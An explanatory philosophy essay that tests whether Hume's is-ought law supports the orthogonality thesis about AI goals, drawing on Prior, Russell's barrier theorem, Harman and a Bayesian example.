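# From Hume's Law to the Independence of AI Goals: How to Judge the Argument

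## The argument and the claims it joins

Hume's law, a thesis in moral philosophy, holds that no set of purely descriptive sentences, sentences about how things are, entails a sentence about how things ought to be. It is named after the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume, who raised the matter in one paragraph of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). The orthogonality thesis, which comes from the study of artificial intelligence, holds that an artificial agent could have more or less any level of intelligence and still pursue more or less any goal. The philosopher Bostrom (2012) argued for it in *The Superintelligent Will*.

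People who worry about advanced AI often offer Hume's law as a reason to believe the orthogonality thesis. Informally, they argue that no "ought" follows from facts alone, so a machine that learned every fact could still want anything. If that is right, nobody can count on a very intelligent machine to work out that it should treat people well.

The inference begins with a claim about sentences and ends with a claim about which minds are possible. It needs several other claims in between, although it feels like a single step.

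### What the words mean

A sentence is descriptive if a person who asserts it is saying how things are, were, will be or would be, as in "The bridge would fall if a lorry crossed it." It is normative, or an ought-sentence, if the speaker is saying what ought to be or be done, or what is better or worse, as in "You ought to repay the loan." One way to tell them apart, from the AI Alignment Forum's wiki page *Orthogonality Thesis*, is that ought-sentences rank things. "It's better to go outside than stay inside" ranks one action above another, while a sentence describing sunlight does not rank anything.

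Some descriptive sentences look normative. "Most people think lying is wrong" is descriptive because it reports an opinion, and "The plant must have water to live" is descriptive too. A machine could therefore know everything about human moral opinion and still hold no ought-belief, meaning a belief whose content is itself normative.

Premises entail a conclusion when it is impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false. "Fritz is a bachelor" entails "Fritz has no wife." "It has rained every day this week" may be a good reason to expect rain tomorrow, but it does not entail that it will rain. Hume's law is about entailment, and it holds only if we set aside some trivial counterexamples that logicians have found.

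An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to something else. A woman may save money to buy a boat and want the boat so that she can sail, but have no further reason for wanting to sail. Bostrom asks readers to imagine machines with much odder final goals, such as counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay or calculating the decimals of pi for ever. Such a machine "wants" to count sand only in the sense that it chooses actions that lead to sand being counted.

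Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". He distinguishes it from "rationality", which some philosophers take to require more. Derek Parfit, for instance, imagined a man who cares about his future pains in the usual way, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over a mild ache on a Monday. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no side, since the man could still be superb at predicting events and planning for them, which is enough to make him intelligent in Bostrom's sense.

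### Three claims in Hume's *Treatise*

Modern writers tend to conflate several of Hume's ideas. The AI Alignment Forum page, under the heading "Hume's Guillotine", quotes his remark about a scratched finger and then the paragraph on is and ought, as if both expressed one principle. The two passages come from different books of the *Treatise* and belong to different arguments.

The is-ought paragraph closes *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, the section in which Hume attacks the idea that we find out right and wrong by reasoning. Hume has noticed that writers on morals argue for a while about God or human affairs, always with "is" and "is not", and then suddenly put an "ought" in every sentence. He says this "ought" expresses "some new relation or affirmation", so the writer should give a reason for what "seems altogether inconceivable", that it can be deduced from sentences of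 a quite different kind. The philosopher Pigden, in *On the Triviality of Hume's Law*, reads this as a point of general logic: "in logic you cannot get out what you haven't put in".

Scholars dispute what Hume meant the paragraph to show. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy*, the dominant twentieth-century reading is that no ought can be inferred from an is. On other readings it describes, Hume meant only that demonstration cannot discover virtue, or that the initial discovery of virtue requires feeling as well as reason. Qu, in *Laying Down Hume's Law*, divides the literature into those who find a prohibition and those who find a challenge that a careful moralist could meet. He defends a stronger prohibition, which covers probable arguments as well as deductive ones. Readers can judge the thesis now named after Hume without settling this dispute.

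Earlier in the same section, Hume argues that morality influences what people do. The thought that an act is unjust deters them, and the thought of an obligation drives them on: "Morals excite passions, and produce or prevent actions." Reason by itself has no such influence, he argues, so the rules of morality are not conclusions of reason. His premise that morality influences action is awkward for anybody who wants to use this argument to support the orthogonality thesis. If morals do move those who hold them, a machine that somehow came to hold moral views might be moved by them as well.

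A few pages later, Hume makes a remark that comes closer to the question about machines. His opponents believed that right and wrong bind every rational being, including God. Hume replies, "'Tis one thing to know virtue, and another to conform the will to it." His opponents would have to show that moral knowledge influences the will of every well-disposed mind, however much those minds differ in other respects. He thinks nobody can show this in advance of experience.

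The claim about reason and desire is in Book 2, in *Of the influencing motives of the will*. Hume says we use reason in two ways: to trace relations between ideas, as in arithmetic, and to discover what causes what. Neither gives us an impulse to act. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to know what sum will pay his debt, and if he wanted nothing, the arithmetic would not move him to act. Likewise, learning that one thing causes another will not move us if we care about neither. Hume therefore writes that "Reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions", where "passions" covers what we would call emotions, feelings and desires.

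Hume counts a passion as unreasonable only when it rests on a belief in something that does not exist, or when the person chooses means that will not bring about the end. Otherwise, he thinks no preference is unreasonable. He writes that it is "not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world" to a scratch on one's finger.

Learning facts can still change our desires. In Hume's example, a man who longs for a fruit stops longing for it once someone convinces him that it does not taste as he supposed. In *Hume*, a survey of Hume's ethics, Millican warns against the common reading that beliefs cannot cause actions, because Hume plainly held that believing pleasure or pain is coming does cause them. Millican's more modest point is that knowing facts cannot motivate us unless we care about them.

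### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom's thesis is that "intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely ..." In other words, he writes, an agent with "more or less any level of intelligence" could have "more or less any final goal". On a graph with intelligence along one axis and goals along the other, nearly every point would stand for an agent that could exist.

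The phrase "more or less" allows for exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and an agent with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Bostrom is also clear that his claim is about what is possible. It does not follow that engineers could easily give a superintelligent system a goal of their choosing, even if they knew how to build one.

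Bostrom does turn to Hume for support, though he uses the Humean theory of motivation, which holds that beliefs alone never move an agent to act and that some desire is also needed. He uses it to answer the objection that enough intelligence brings certain beliefs, for example about what is good, and that those beliefs then bring certain motives. If beliefs never motivate on their own, those beliefs need not bring the motives. He adds that his thesis could be true even if the Humean theory were false.

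The argument from Hume's law tries to block the same objection earlier, at the step from intelligence to a belief about what is good. According to this argument, the machine never forms such a belief, so the question of whether the belief would motivate it does not arise.

### The chain and its missing premises

Written out, the argument has four lines.

1. No set of descriptive sentences entails a normative sentence. (Hume's law)
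2. So a reasoner that has only facts to go on never forms an ought-belief.
3. So learning facts never gives a reasoner a new final goal.
4. So more or less any final goal can go with more or less any level of intelligence.

Philosophers have drawn too much from Hume's law before. Many took it to support non-cognitivism, the view that moral judgements state no facts and instead express emotion or prescribe action. Frank Snare could not see how it did, since Hume's law seemed to follow from non-cognitivism and not the other way round. Pigden, in *Snare's Puzzle/Hume's Purpose*, found that even deriving the law from non-cognitivism requires an extra premise, that a valid deduction adds nothing to what its premises contain. The best argument he could construct from the law to non-cognitivism was an inference to the best explanation, on which Hume's law is true and non-cognitivism would help to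 explain why. He rejected it because the extra premise about deduction explains the law without non-cognitivism.

The argument about AI goals needs the same kind of check. Its first line is about sentences, while the other three are about beliefs, goals and possible agents, which the first line doesn't mention. One can find the missing premises by looking, at each "so", for a possible case in which the line above is true and the line below is false.

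Hume's law does not imply that a reasoner with only facts forms no ought-beliefs, because both people and machines believe many things that they cannot deduce. A doctor who sees a rash and a fever may believe that the child has measles, although the symptoms do not entail it. Similarly, a machine might read ten thousand court reports and come to believe that cruelty is wrong. The reports do not entail this, so Hume's law still holds even though the machine has an ought-belief. Qu draws this distinction when he explains what the law forbids. By "inference" he means that premises successfully establish a conclusion, not a process in somebody's head.

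To rule out the machine with the court reports, the argument needs the premise that a reasoner comes to believe only what it can deduce from descriptive facts. We can call this the belief premise. With it, line 2 does follow, because a reasoner could form an ought-belief only by deducing it from descriptive facts, and by Hume's law there are no such deductions.

A machine with no ought-beliefs might still acquire a new final goal by learning. Consider a girl who learns chess to please her father and twenty years later plays for its own sake. She need never have concluded that she ought to play, or that chess is good. If reading about birds can similarly give a machine the final goal of a world with more birds, without an ought-belief, then line 2 is true of that machine and line 3 is false. The goal premise, that reasoning can give an agent a new final goal only by way of an ought-belief,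 excludes this case.

Under the goal premise, a new final goal requires an ought-belief, but an ought-belief may or may not be enough to produce one. Motivational internalists think that a moral judgement necessarily brings some motivation with it, and externalists deny this. The dispute matters most to a reader who rejects the belief premise. If machines do form ought-beliefs but are never motivated by them, line 3 can still hold as long as the goal premise does. But the argument then rests on the Humean theory of motivation and no longer uses Hume's law.

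The last move goes from learning to the whole range of possible agents. Even if learning facts never changes a final goal, every agent anyone could build might begin with the same one, such as its own survival. Then no intelligent sand-counter would be possible, and line 4 would be false. Or agents might be able to begin with all sorts of goals, but the only way to make one much more intelligent might be to alter its workings in a way that also shifts its goals. Intelligence and goals would then still be tied together, even though learning facts left goals unchanged.

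The argument needs the variety premise against both cases. The premise is that a system can start with almost any final goal and that growing more intelligent only improves its reasoning about facts. The second half does not follow from Bostrom's definition of intelligence, though it can sound as if it does. His definition specifies what it is for a system to be more intelligent, but not what else changes in the system as it becomes more intelligent.

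Line 3 is also a much stronger claim than the orthogonality thesis requires, because it covers every reasoner that learns facts, while Bostrom's thesis needs only one possible agent for each pairing of intelligence and goal. Finding a machine that had picked up kindness from reading would break this argument, but refuting the thesis would require showing that no machine of that intelligence could lack kindness.

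## First check: stating Hume's law so that it is true

The argument about AI goals starts from Hume's law, which is false when stated simply as "no ought follows from an is". The New Zealand logician Arthur Prior showed this in 1960. "Tea is common in England" entails "Either tea is common in England or all New Zealanders ought to be shot", because a true sentence stays true when we add "or" and anything we like. If the either-or sentence is normative, a descriptive sentence has entailed a normative one. If it is descriptive, we can combine it with another descriptive sentence, "Tea is not common in England", and the two together entail the normative sentence "All New Zealanders ought to be shot".

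Several logicians have since looked for a version of the law that survives this. In *Logic and the Autonomy of Ethics*, Pigden (1989) proved that if "ought" appears only in the conclusion of a valid argument, we can replace it with any other expression of the same grammatical type and the argument stays valid. For example, tea's being common in England equally entails that either tea is common there or all New Zealanders are hedgehogs. Gerhard Schurz's 1997 proof, which Pigden (2025) describes in a review of *Barriers to Entailment*, treats "ought" as part of logic and shows that when it appears only in the conclusion, we can replace whatever it governs. The same premise therefore also entails that either tea is common in England or all New Zealanders ought to be pampered.

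The philosopher Gillian Russell, who wrote the book under review (2023), had proved her version of the law in *How to Prove Hume's Law* (2021). Unlike Schurz's, her version does not need an agreed list of normative words. She counts this as an advantage, because people who disagree about Hume's law often disagree about which words are normative.

### Russell's definitions and theorem

Russell starts from the idea that a sentence is normative if its truth depends on which standards are the right ones. To make this exact she uses models. A model is a miniature set-up in which every sentence of a simple language comes out true or false, and logicians use models to test whether a conclusion follows from its premises. Each of Russell's models has four parts:

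- a collection of possible worlds, which are ways things could be;
- one world marked as the actual one;
- one or more worlds marked as ideal (Russell's word is "superb");
- a record of which simple sentences, such as "Tea is common", are true in which worlds.

"Tea is common" is true in the model if it is true in the actual world. "Ann ought to repay her loan" is true if Ann repays it in every ideal world, and "Ann may repay her loan" is true if she repays it in at least one. "Necessarily, Ann repays her loan" is true if she repays it in every world, ideal or not. Premises entail a conclusion if no model makes the premises true and the conclusion false.

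Suppose we change only which worlds count as ideal, keeping the worlds, the actual world and the record of simple facts the same. By Russell's definition, a sentence is normative if such a switch turns it from true to false in at least one model. It is descriptive if no switch changes its truth value in any model. A set of premises is descriptive if, whenever all its members are true, they all remain true after any switch. This always holds when each member is descriptive.

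The test does not depend on vocabulary. "Either Ann ought to repay her loan or it is not the case that she ought to" contains "ought" but is true in every model, so no switch can make it false and it counts as descriptive. It follows from any fact, but this is not a counterexample to Hume's law because the sentence is descriptive.

Russell's theorem is that descriptive premises do not entail a normative conclusion unless, in every model where the premises are true, the conclusion is true however we switch the ideal worlds.

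To prove this, suppose the "unless" condition fails. Then there is some model in which the premises are true and some switch of its ideal worlds that makes the conclusion false. The premises are descriptive, so they are still true after the switch. The switched model has true premises and a false conclusion, so the premises do not entail the conclusion.

The formal language in Russell's paper has symbols for "ought" and "may" but none for "better" or "worse", which also count as normative here. This omission matters little, because she derives the theorem from a more general theorem that works for any kind of switch. A logician could replace each model's set of ideal worlds with a ranking of worlds, switch the ranking, and use the same proof.

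### A model with two worlds

Suppose there are two possible worlds. In World 1, tea is common and Ann does not repay her loan. In World 2, tea is not common and Ann repays it. Either world could be the actual one, and the ideal worlds could be World 1 alone, World 2 alone, or both.

| Actual world | Ideal worlds | "Tea is common" | "Ann ought to repay" | "Tea is common or Ann ought to repay" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
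| World 1 | World 2 | true | true | true |
| World 1 | World 1 | true | false | true |
| World 1 | both | true | false | true |
| World 2 | World 2 | false | true | true |
| World 2 | World 1 | false | false | false |
| World 2 | both | false | false | false |

Switching the ideal world moves us between rows that share the same actual world. When World 1 is actual, "Tea is common" is true whichever world is ideal, because its truth depends only on the actual world. "Ann ought to repay" is true when World 2 is ideal and false when World 1 is. The row where World 1 is both actual and ideal therefore makes "Tea is common" true and "Ann ought to repay" false, which is enough to show that the first does not entail the second.

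The last column shows Prior's either-or sentence with Ann in place of the New Zealanders. It is normative because, while World 2 is actual, a switch can turn it from true to false. This classification fits most people's intuitions about such sentences. "Tea is not common" does not entail "Ann ought to repay". To get from one to the other, we would have to add something like "Tea is common or Ann ought to repay", and it is natural to think that the ought comes in with that addition.

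In an earlier attempt, *Barriers to Consequence* (2010), Restall and Russell classed either-or sentences as neither descriptive nor normative. Brown observes in *Two Versions of Hume's Law* that the resulting law is not the one Prior attacked, because Prior's dilemma assumes that every sentence is one or the other. Under Russell's later definitions every sentence is either descriptive or normative, so she has to face the dilemma directly.

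She can do so because of the "unless" clause. "Tea is common" is descriptive and entails "Tea is common or Ann ought to repay", which is normative. But if tea is common in a model, it stays common when we switch the ideal worlds, so the either-or sentence stays true too, as it does in the first three rows. Prior's inference is therefore one of the theorem's exceptions.

His other inference goes from "Tea is not common" and "Tea is common or Ann ought to repay" to "Ann ought to repay". Both premises are true in the fourth row, but the either-or premise becomes false if we make World 1 the ideal world, so it is not descriptive and the theorem does not apply. This is expected, since that premise already contains an "ought".

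Using the two inferences one after the other also fails to get an ought out of facts, because the first derives the either-or sentence from the fact that tea is common, and the second derives the ought only if tea is not common. The logician Humberstone, in *A Farewell to Fragility* (2024), a long critical notice of Russell's book, traces this point to a reply to Prior by J. M. Shorter.

### How much the "unless" clause lets in

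Russell defends the clause against readers who might suspect that she added it only to save the theorem. She argues that the same exception turns up where nobody would call it a trick, and borrows an example from the philosopher David Lewis. He imagined two gods, one living on the tallest mountain and the other on the coldest, only one of whom throws thunderbolts. Suppose each god knows every truth that can be stated without words like "I" and "here". Neither can deduce "I throw thunderbolts", because they know the same facts and the sentence is true for only one of them. But if they know that all gods live on mountains, each can deduce "If I am a god, I live on a mountain", because that fact makes the sentence true for both of them.

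Some ought-sentences behave in the same way. Many philosophers accept that ought implies can, and George Mavrodes pointed out in 1964 that this appears to refute Hume's law. If Ann cannot repay her loan, it follows that it is not the case that she ought to repay it, and the premise is a fact about what Ann can do. The inference is valid in Russell's models, because if Ann repays in no world, she repays in no ideal world, whichever worlds are ideal. So it falls under the clause. Vranas (2010), in *Comments on Greg Restall & Gillian Russell's "Barriers to Implication"*, raised a related case against the earlier version of the theorem, that "A is necessary" entails "A is obligatory". This inference also falls under the clause, because whatever happens in every world happens in every ideal world.

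Humberstone objects that the "unless" clause may be too generous. He suggests that it was meant for borderline cases but could turn out to be "a gaping hole" through which the clearest counterexamples escape. His example is a barrier between "Everything is F" and "Something is F", which nobody would believe in because the first obviously entails the second. With a suitable choice of switch, Russell's general theorem still yields a barrier here, and the obvious counterexample falls under the "unless" clause. So proving a barrier theorem with this clause does not yet show that the barrier rules out much.

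For ought-sentences, though, we can work out how large the gap in Hume's law is. Suppose a model of some descriptive facts contains a world in which Ann does not repay her loan. We could make that world the only ideal one, and the facts would still be true while "Ann ought to repay" would be false. So descriptive facts entail that Ann ought to repay only if they entail that she repays in every possible world, meaning that she could not do otherwise. By the same reasoning, for the facts to entail that it is not the case that she ought to repay, they must entail that she cannot repay.

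This does not affect the use of Hume's law in the argument about AI. Descriptive facts entail an ought only in cases where there was nothing to choose. Someone choosing between two courses of action that are both possible cannot deduce from descriptive facts alone that they ought to take one and not the other.

Facts can also entail conditional oughts, which are more useful. Another of Prior's examples, which Pigden discusses in his 1989 paper, runs from "Undertakers are church officers" to "If church officers ought to be reverent, undertakers ought to be reverent." Given the premise, that conclusion is true whichever worlds are ideal. It gives undertakers no duty unless church officers already have one. But someone who believes that church officers ought to be reverent can conclude that undertakers ought to be too, on learning that they are church officers. A reasoner with even one general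 ought-belief could therefore deduce many particular ones as it learned more facts, without violating Hume's law, which only limits reasoners that start with no ought-beliefs.

### The same barrier for universal and future sentences

Russell's general theorem also covers inferences that have nothing to do with ethics, such as those from particular sentences to universal ones. The switch here is to add things to the model. Pigden's review gives the example of the Cambridge spies, a group of British agents who worked for the Soviet Union. "Burgess and Maclean fled to Russia" stays true however many other spies we add. "All the Cambridge spies fled to Russia" is true in a model that contains only those two, but becomes false when we add Blunt and Cairncross, who did not flee there. By the theorem, particular sentences do not entail universal ones, with an exception of the same form as before.

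Another case is the step from the past to the future. Russell takes a model with several possible worlds and replaces the actual world's future with that of another, leaving the present and past unchanged. "It rained yesterday" is still true after the swap, but "It will rain tomorrow" may have become false. So sentences about the past do not entail sentences about the future, again with the exception. The exception covers, for example, the inference from "Travel faster than light is impossible" to "Nobody will ever travel faster than light." If nobody travels faster than light in any possible world, swapping futures cannot make it happen.

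Prior's trick works against these barriers as well. "Moore was an Apostle" (a member of a Cambridge society) entails "Either Moore was an Apostle or there will be a climate catastrophe", and we can build the corresponding dilemma about whether the second sentence is about the past or the future. Pigden concludes that we cannot derive substantive oughts from facts for essentially the same reason that we cannot derive substantive predictions from the past or generalisations from particular cases. Nobody infers from this that predictions and generalisations are not factual or lack truth values. "All the Cambridge spies fled to Russia", for example, is a generalisation, and it is false. So Russell's proof does not support a strong divide between facts and values, on which value-claims state no facts and are neither true nor false. Pigden says the same of his own proof.

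This adds to his earlier case against reading non-cognitivism into Hume's law. It does not refute non-cognitivism, which people may hold for other reasons, but the gap in logic is not evidence for it. Claims about yesterday's weather don't entail claims about tomorrow's either, and people still form reasonable beliefs about tomorrow's weather.

### What the theorem leaves open

Hume's law leaves open whether ought-sentences can be true. In each of Russell's models, every ought-sentence has a truth value, and a philosopher who believes in moral truth can add that one choice of ideal worlds is the correct one. Toomas Karmo, whose treatment of Prior's puzzle Humberstone compares with Russell's, does this by taking "true", said of a moral sentence, to mean true by the correct ethical standard. Accepting both Hume's law and moral truth is not eccentric. According to Pigden's 1989 paper, Ralph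 Cudworth, a rationalist who believed that reason discovers moral truths, brought the idea behind Hume's law into British philosophy, and Thomas Reid, who also took moral judgements to be descriptions, readily accepted Hume's remark.

Russell's theorem also allows facts and oughts to be linked by the meanings of words. "Fritz is a bachelor" entails "Fritz has no wife" in a wide sense that includes the meanings of words, but the theorem is about logical entailment, which is narrower. Logic does not connect the word "bachelor" with wives, so a model can make the first sentence true and the second false unless we add the definition of "bachelor" as a premise. If "wrong" simply meant "forbidden by God", then "God forbids lying" would entail "Lying is wrong" in the wide sense, and Russell's theorem would still be true.

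Pigden answered in 1989 that we may properly call a definition of this sort moral. The argument from God's commands to duties then has a moral premise after all, and the law survives. He also separates three claims that people often confuse. The first, which he defends against Prior, is that moral conclusions do not follow logically from non-moral premises. The second is that moral words mean something different from any non-moral words. The third is that moral properties are a special kind of property, over and above the natural ones. He argues that the first claim entails neither of the others. Even if no non-moral word means the same as "good", goodness might turn out to be a natural property, just as scientists found that heat is a form of motion.

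In the wide sense of Hume's law, an ought follows from facts if no possible case makes the facts true and the ought false. Russell's proof does not rule out such definitions, so anyone who wants the law in this sense has to argue separately that there are none. This gap matters to the argument about AI, because a machine that learned a correct definition of "wrong" along with the rest of the language could use it to deduce oughts from facts.

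A connection can also be necessary without being a matter of logic or meaning. Most moral philosophers accept that the moral supervenes on the non-moral, which means that two acts cannot differ morally unless they differ in some other way. If one lie is wrong and another is not, something else must distinguish them, such as who got hurt. This suggests that the non-moral facts about an act somehow fix whether it is wrong, and some have taken that to be an exception to Hume's law. Pigden replies in his review that a sentence such as "If an act has these features, it is wrong" is not a truth of logic, even if it is necessarily true. Similarly, a glass that contains water must contain hydrogen, but nobody could have deduced this from the word "water" by logic alone. Moral facts might likewise follow necessarily from facts that a machine knows, and the machine might still be unable to deduce them.

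The theorem does not cover non-deductive support either. Russell's proof gives no reason to think that the machine's court reports do or don't make it more reasonable to believe that cruelty is wrong.

Russell proves the law using worlds, a mark on some of them, and sentences that are true or false. These models contain no agents, so nobody in them believes any of the sentences or has a goal.

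## Second check: whether what cannot be deduced can still be believed

The argument about AI moves from Hume's law to the claim that a reasoner with only facts to go on never forms an ought-belief. This step needs the belief premise, that a reasoner comes to believe only what it can deduce from descriptive facts. Few people would accept this premise if they saw it written down, but it is easy to miss because "inference" can mean both what follows from some sentences and what people do when they think.

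### What follows and what to believe

Harman (1984), in *Logic and Reasoning*, distinguished implication from reasoning. Implication is a relation between sentences that holds whether or not anybody thinks about them. Reasoning, for Harman, is a way of changing one's mind, and it can remove beliefs as well as add them.

Suppose Ann believes that the library opens every Monday and that today is Monday, which together imply that the library is open today. She arrives and finds the doors locked. The implication still holds, but instead of believing the conclusion she should give up one of her two beliefs, and she cannot work out which by logic alone. Harman also points out that every belief implies endless others, such as "The library opens on Mondays or hedgehogs can fly", and that it would be foolish to fill a finite memory with them. He even thinks it is sometimes reasonable to hold beliefs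 that cannot all be true. For example, any sensible person believes that at least one of their beliefs is false, which guarantees that their beliefs are not all true.

In 2004 the philosopher John MacFarlane asked which principles, if any, connect facts about logic with how people ought to reason, and he called them bridge principles. A simple one would be "If your beliefs entail something, you ought to believe it", which Harman's examples refute. Others weaken "ought" to "have some reason to", or apply only to entailments that the person has noticed. Evershed (2021), in *Another way logic might be normative*, counts seventy-two variants. MacFarlane found that none met all seven of his conditions for a good principle, because some of the conditions conflict. For instance, it always seems wrong to believe two things and disbelieve the two together. Yet someone who has written a carefully researched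 book has good reason to believe each sentence in it, and also to believe that it contains a mistake somewhere.

These principles concern what follows from a person's beliefs. Evershed also proposes principles for what does not follow, which is the case Hume's law concerns. Roughly, you ought not to come to believe a conclusion by deducing it from premises that do not entail it. He requires any such principle to let you reach the same belief in other ways. For example, "The sun has risen every previous morning" does not entail that it will rise tomorrow, but a principle that forbade us to expect it on that basis would be bad.

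Applied to Hume's law, this means the machine with the court reports should not claim to have deduced from them that cruelty is wrong, but it may still have reason to believe that it is.

A bridge principle about what a reasoner ought to believe also doesn't by itself establish the belief premise, which is about what the reasoner will believe. People form many beliefs through bad reasoning, and a machine that reached an ought-belief through a fallacy would still hold it. A defender of the argument could fairly answer that a very intelligent machine would commit few fallacies, but this helps only if every route from facts to an ought-belief involves a fallacy.

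### How an ought-belief can arise without a deduction

Some moral judgements seem to involve no reasoning. Väyrynen (2008), in *Some Good and Bad News for Ethical Intuitionism*, discusses the view that we have some moral knowledge that we don't infer from other things we know. In an example he takes from Harman, you turn a corner and see some young hoodlums setting fire to a cat. You do not need to work out that this is wrong. Michael Watkins and Kelly Dean Jolley compare this to the way a taster with a trained palate can know that a wine is fine without going through an argument.

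The philosopher Nicholas Sturgeon suspects that such judgements do rest on inference, in a broad sense that includes steps we are not aware of. A physicist who sees a vapour trail and thinks "There goes a proton" is relying on a lot of theory. The person who sees the burning cat may be relying on moral beliefs she already has in the same way. If Sturgeon is right, she had ought-beliefs before she turned the corner, and if he is wrong, she formed one on the spot. Either way, she did not deduce an ought-belief from descriptive facts alone.

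People can also acquire moral beliefs through testimony, without deducing them. Suppose a girl believes that stealing is wrong because her mother told her so. Her mother's saying so does not entail that stealing is wrong. To make the deduction valid, we would have to add the premise that what her mother says about right and wrong is true, and that premise is not purely descriptive. But children usually believe their parents without first checking such a premise, and the girl probably learned the capital of France in the same way.

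Language models, the programs behind today's chatbots, learn by predicting the next word in large amounts of text. The text contains "Cruelty is wrong" as well as "Paris is in France". A record of which words occur in which order is purely descriptive, so by Hume's law no ought follows from it. However, training adjusts the numbers inside the model until its predictions improve, which is different from deducing conclusions from such a record. If this can lead a model to believe that Paris is in France, Hume's law gives no reason to think that it cannot also lead the model to believe that cruelty is wrong. The model might instead believe only that people call cruelty wrong. Logic cannot settle which it believes, so we would have to study the model to find out.

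If a machine trained on such text does not have "only facts to go on", then line 2 does not apply to it, and the argument leaves out language models, the systems many people have in mind when they worry about advanced AI.

An agent might also adopt an ought-belief because it seems to explain something. Harman thinks that for finite creatures like us, all inference is, in a sense, inference to the best explanation. We try to make what we believe more intelligible while changing as little of it as we can. An agent that notices that unrelated societies all condemn betrayal might conclude that they do so partly because betrayal really is wrong. Others will say that evolution explains the agreement without moral facts. The two sides disagree about which explanation is better, and neither has to claim that its conclusion can be deduced.

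Finally, an agent that reasons with probabilities must start with some before it has any evidence. It could start by giving "Cruelty is wrong" a probability of 0.9, or 0.1.

### Laws of nature and forecasts

Russell's theorem has counterparts for universal sentences and for sentences about the future, so no number of observed cases entails that all copper expands when heated. If a barrier to entailment were also a barrier to belief, no agent could believe a law of nature or a forecast.

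This parity argument is especially awkward for defenders of the orthogonality thesis. Bostrom counts skill at prediction as part of intelligence, so a machine that believed only what it could deduce from observed facts would not be intelligent in his sense. The belief premise therefore rules out the intelligent machines that the thesis is about.

Pigden made the related point in 1989 that no substantive conclusion about hedgehogs follows from premises that do not mention them. He thinks the gap between facts and oughts came to look special partly because many mid-twentieth-century philosophers were verificationists. They tied the meaning of a statement to the observations that would verify it, so they thought that statements about hedgehogs did follow from statements about sensations. Ethics then seemed to be the only subject with a gap, but without verificationism there are gaps everywhere.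 Nelson (2007), in *More Bad News for the Logical Autonomy of Ethics*, notes that philosophers have used the same form of sceptical argument against belief in physical objects and belief in the past.

The best reply to the parity argument is that laws entail observations, though observations do not entail laws, whereas with oughts and observations neither entails the other. "All copper expands when heated", together with "This is copper and I am heating it", entails "This will expand". If the copper had not expanded, the law would have been false, so seeing it expand supports the law. "This act is wrong" does not entail any particular observation. We can get a prediction by adding that careful judges condemn wrong acts, but this assumption links oughts to facts, and to check it by observation we would already have to know which acts are wrong.

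One might object that oughts do entail some facts. Basl and Coons (2017), in *Ought to Is*, give the example that if we ought to reduce suffering, then we can. They also imagine a student, Smart Alec, who is convinced that it is never wrong to maximise utility (roughly, total well-being) and always wrong to kill an innocent child. He concludes that killing an innocent child never maximises utility, and is pleased to have learned something about the world from moral reasoning alone. His deduction is valid, but everyone thinks he should reconsider his principles instead.

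Basl and Coons explain this by asking whether Alec takes his principles to be true however the facts turn out. If he does, the principles imply that killing an innocent child could not maximise utility. We know that it could, so he must give up one of the principles. If he thinks their truth depends on the facts, they argue, he is either using a false premise or relying on non-moral assumptions that already entail his conclusion.

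This helps the reply to the parity argument. If a moral principle is supposed to hold in every possible situation, an imagined counterexample damages it as much as a real one, and we can find one without observing anything. Laws of nature are different, because imagining copper that shrinks when heated gives us no evidence about whether copper actually expands.

But the reply makes science look simpler than it is. "There are protons" entails that someone will see a vapour trail only if we add assumptions about how the apparatus works, and some of those assumptions are about unobservable things. According to Väyrynen, Sturgeon explains the gap between facts and oughts the same way. Claims about ethics, unobservable things and other people's minds all need background assumptions from their own subject before evidence can bear on them. Forecasts also need a linking assumption. "It will rain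 tomorrow" entails nothing about the weather up to today. To support it from past weather, we have to assume that the future will resemble the past, and Hume argued that no reasoning could establish this.

So ethics is not the only subject that needs linking assumptions, but some of these assumptions are more secure than others. Physicists can test their assumptions about protons with different instruments, and a mistake is likely to lead eventually to a failed prediction. It is much harder to think of a test that would show whether judges condemn acts because they are wrong or just condemn the acts that their parents condemned. Every intelligent machine also needs to assume that the future will resemble the past, because otherwise it could not predict anything. It does not obviously need any assumption about which acts are wrong, since it could predict what judges will condemn by studying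 the judges.

The parity argument therefore refutes the belief premise, because intelligent agents believe laws and forecasts without deducing them, and one such case is enough. The argument does not show that facts support oughts as well as they support laws, or that any agent intelligent enough to believe the laws will also believe the oughts.

### A Bayesian example

In the Bayesian approach to evidence, an agent gives each claim a probability and revises it by a fixed rule as it learns more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* explains that how far evidence supports a hypothesis depends on how likely the hypothesis makes that evidence. The hypothesis does not have to entail the evidence.

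Let N be "The act is wrong" and let D be "Careful judges condemn it". Suppose an agent starts with no leaning either way, so P(N), the probability of N, is 0.5. The agent thinks careful judges would condemn the act with probability 0.8 if the act is wrong and 0.3 if it is not. Then the agent learns D.

Imagine a hundred such acts. By the agent's lights fifty of them are wrong, and the judges condemn forty of those. They also condemn fifteen of the other fifty. That makes fifty-five condemned acts, of which forty are wrong, so the new probability of N is 40/55, or about 0.73. In symbols,

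P(N given D) = (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.40 / 0.55 ≈ 0.73.

The agent is now more confident that the act is wrong, though it has learned only a descriptive fact. It has not violated Hume's law, because D does not entail N. It still assigns a probability of about 0.27 to the act not being wrong.

Other agents could learn the same fact and draw different conclusions.

| Starting probability of N | Probability of D if N is true | Probability of D if N is false | Probability of N after learning D |
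|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.73 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.27 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.23 |
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 |

The second agent thinks that judges would condemn the act whether or not it was wrong, perhaps because they only repeat what their parents said, so it learns nothing about N from their condemnation. The third thinks judges usually get morality backwards. The fourth agrees with the first about the judges but started out thinking the act was probably fine. The fifth is certain that the act is not wrong, so no evidence of this kind will change its mind. All five agents obey the rules of probability.

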